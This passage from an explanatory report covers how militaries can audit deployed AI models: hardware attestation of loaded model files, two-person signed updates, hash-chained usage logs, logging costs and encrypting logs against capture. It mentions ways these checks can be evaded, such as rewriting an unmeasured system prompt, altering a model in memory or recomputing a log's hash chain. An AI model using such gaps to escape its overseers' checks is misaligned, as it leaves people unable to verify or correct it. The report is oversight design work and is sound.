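Hardware attestation provides evidence of which model file the computer actually loaded, whereas good records show which file the engineers meant to install. A protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the computer starts, and the system can record the model file's fingerprint in the same way. An auditor sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints. The random number prevents someone from presenting an old report as current. The auditor then compares the fingerprints with the approved list.

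The report proves that a chip with a particular key recorded those files, as long as the chip and its key are sound. It doesn't prove that the model behaves well, and it covers only what the designers chose to measure. If they left out the system prompt, somebody could rewrite the model's instructions without changing the report. An attacker who altered the model in memory after it was loaded might also escape notice.

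Attestation takes a field computer little time. Reading 35 gigabytes at half a gigabyte per second takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable at start-up. Isolation is a bigger difficulty, because a machine without a connection can't look up whether a chip's key is now known to be compromised, so somebody has to bring it an updated list. Older computers may lack a suitable chip, in which case their users have to rely on seals, locked rooms and regular fingerprint checks.

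### Two people for every update

The same vehicle might need a corrected model three months later. Under a two-person rule, one engineer prepares the update, and another recomputes its fingerprint and reads the test results. Both sign it with their own keys, and the vehicle's computer rejects any file without both signatures. The second engineer can work from headquarters because the signature is sent with the file.

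This proves that the holders of two keys approved one exact version, which would help the Pentagon meet its duty to prevent unapproved changes. But the second person may not have checked it carefully. After 50 harmless updates, a busy engineer may approve the next one without opening the results. The army could test this by occasionally submitting an update with an obvious fault and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

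The two-person approval rule has to cover filters and instructions as well as weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that operators can change quickly, since retraining may lag behind new threats. But a badly written filter can block half of a unit's legitimate requests, so quick changes still need a second signature. A sensible exception would let one person restore the last approved version in an emergency, because two people have already checked it.

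### Logs of use

Microsoft (2026) says that organisations often can't reconstruct what happened between a request and its outcome once a model is in use, though it is promoting its own remedy for this problem. A useful log entry would record the time, the user, the request, the model's version and instructions, the documents it read, the tools it used and its answer.

Each entry can include the fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. If an officer deletes entry 312, the fingerprint in entry 313 will no longer match the entry before it. Someone with full control of the machine could recompute all the later fingerprints to hide the change, so the unit should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its command. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, short enough to send over a poor radio link.

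An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider last received a fingerprint, but not that the machine logged everything. Engineers could make the model stop answering whenever it can't write to the log, but then a full disk could disable it during a battle. A commander would probably prefer the model to keep working, even if the unit must explain a gap in the log afterwards.

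Users of closed models depend on records that the supplier controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that Google's Vertex service attaches signatures to Gemini 3's responses, including its requests to use tools. The signatures let the provider confirm that nobody has tampered with the exchange, but they don't give an outsider independent proof of where it came from. If a military signs its own logs, a parliamentary or allied auditor faces a similar problem, because the auditor has to trust whoever holds the military's keys.

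### What logging costs

Text takes up very little space. If 20 people in a headquarters each send the model 100 requests a day, and each exchange, including the model's reasoning, runs to 5,000 tokens of about 4 bytes, the text comes to about 40 megabytes a day. Images take much more space, and a complete record of the model's internal computations would be too large to keep. A typical model of this size has about 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each, which comes to about 13 terabytes a day for the same number of requests.

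| What the log contains | Size per request | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 20 kilobytes | 40 megabytes |
| All text and one 2-megabyte image | About 2 megabytes | About 4 gigabytes |
| All text and the internal computations | About 6.6 gigabytes | About 13 terabytes |

A month of text takes up 1.2 gigabytes, a small fraction of the space the model needs, so lack of storage is a poor reason not to log text. It may be a valid reason not to log everything on a small drone that processes video, but the drone could keep a fingerprint of each image and a sample of the images themselves.

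Staff time is a larger burden. At one minute per entry, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to read 2,000 requests, so the unit would have to read a sample and use software to pick out unusual entries. Disconnection also delays any response. If a vehicle returns with its log every two weeks, a fault that began on the first day can continue for the other 13 unless the crew notices it.

### Secrets in the log

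A complete log of an intelligence assistant contains the intelligence the assistant handled. It also shows what the analysts were asking about, which could be more valuable to an enemy than any single report. The log therefore needs at least as much protection as the documents that went into it, and its auditors need the clearances those documents require.

A vehicle near the front line might be captured. Its computer can encrypt each log entry with a public key whose matching private key stays at headquarters, so the machine can add entries but can't read old ones. An enemy who seized the computer would still get whatever was in memory at the time, but not the past month of requests. The crew can't read the log either, even to investigate a strange answer.

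Keeping only fingerprints of the requests would be safer still, but much less useful. An auditor could confirm that a document produced later was the one the model had read, but couldn't recover a missing document. Short messages would still be at risk, because an enemy could compute the fingerprints of thousands of likely orders and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each message before fingerprinting it prevents this, as long as the enemy doesn't get the numbers too.

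Crews may have to destroy a log to keep it from an enemy, and a dishonest user could falsely claim to have destroyed one for that reason. If the unit sends the number of entries along with each fingerprint, an auditor can at least tell how many recorded entries are missing.
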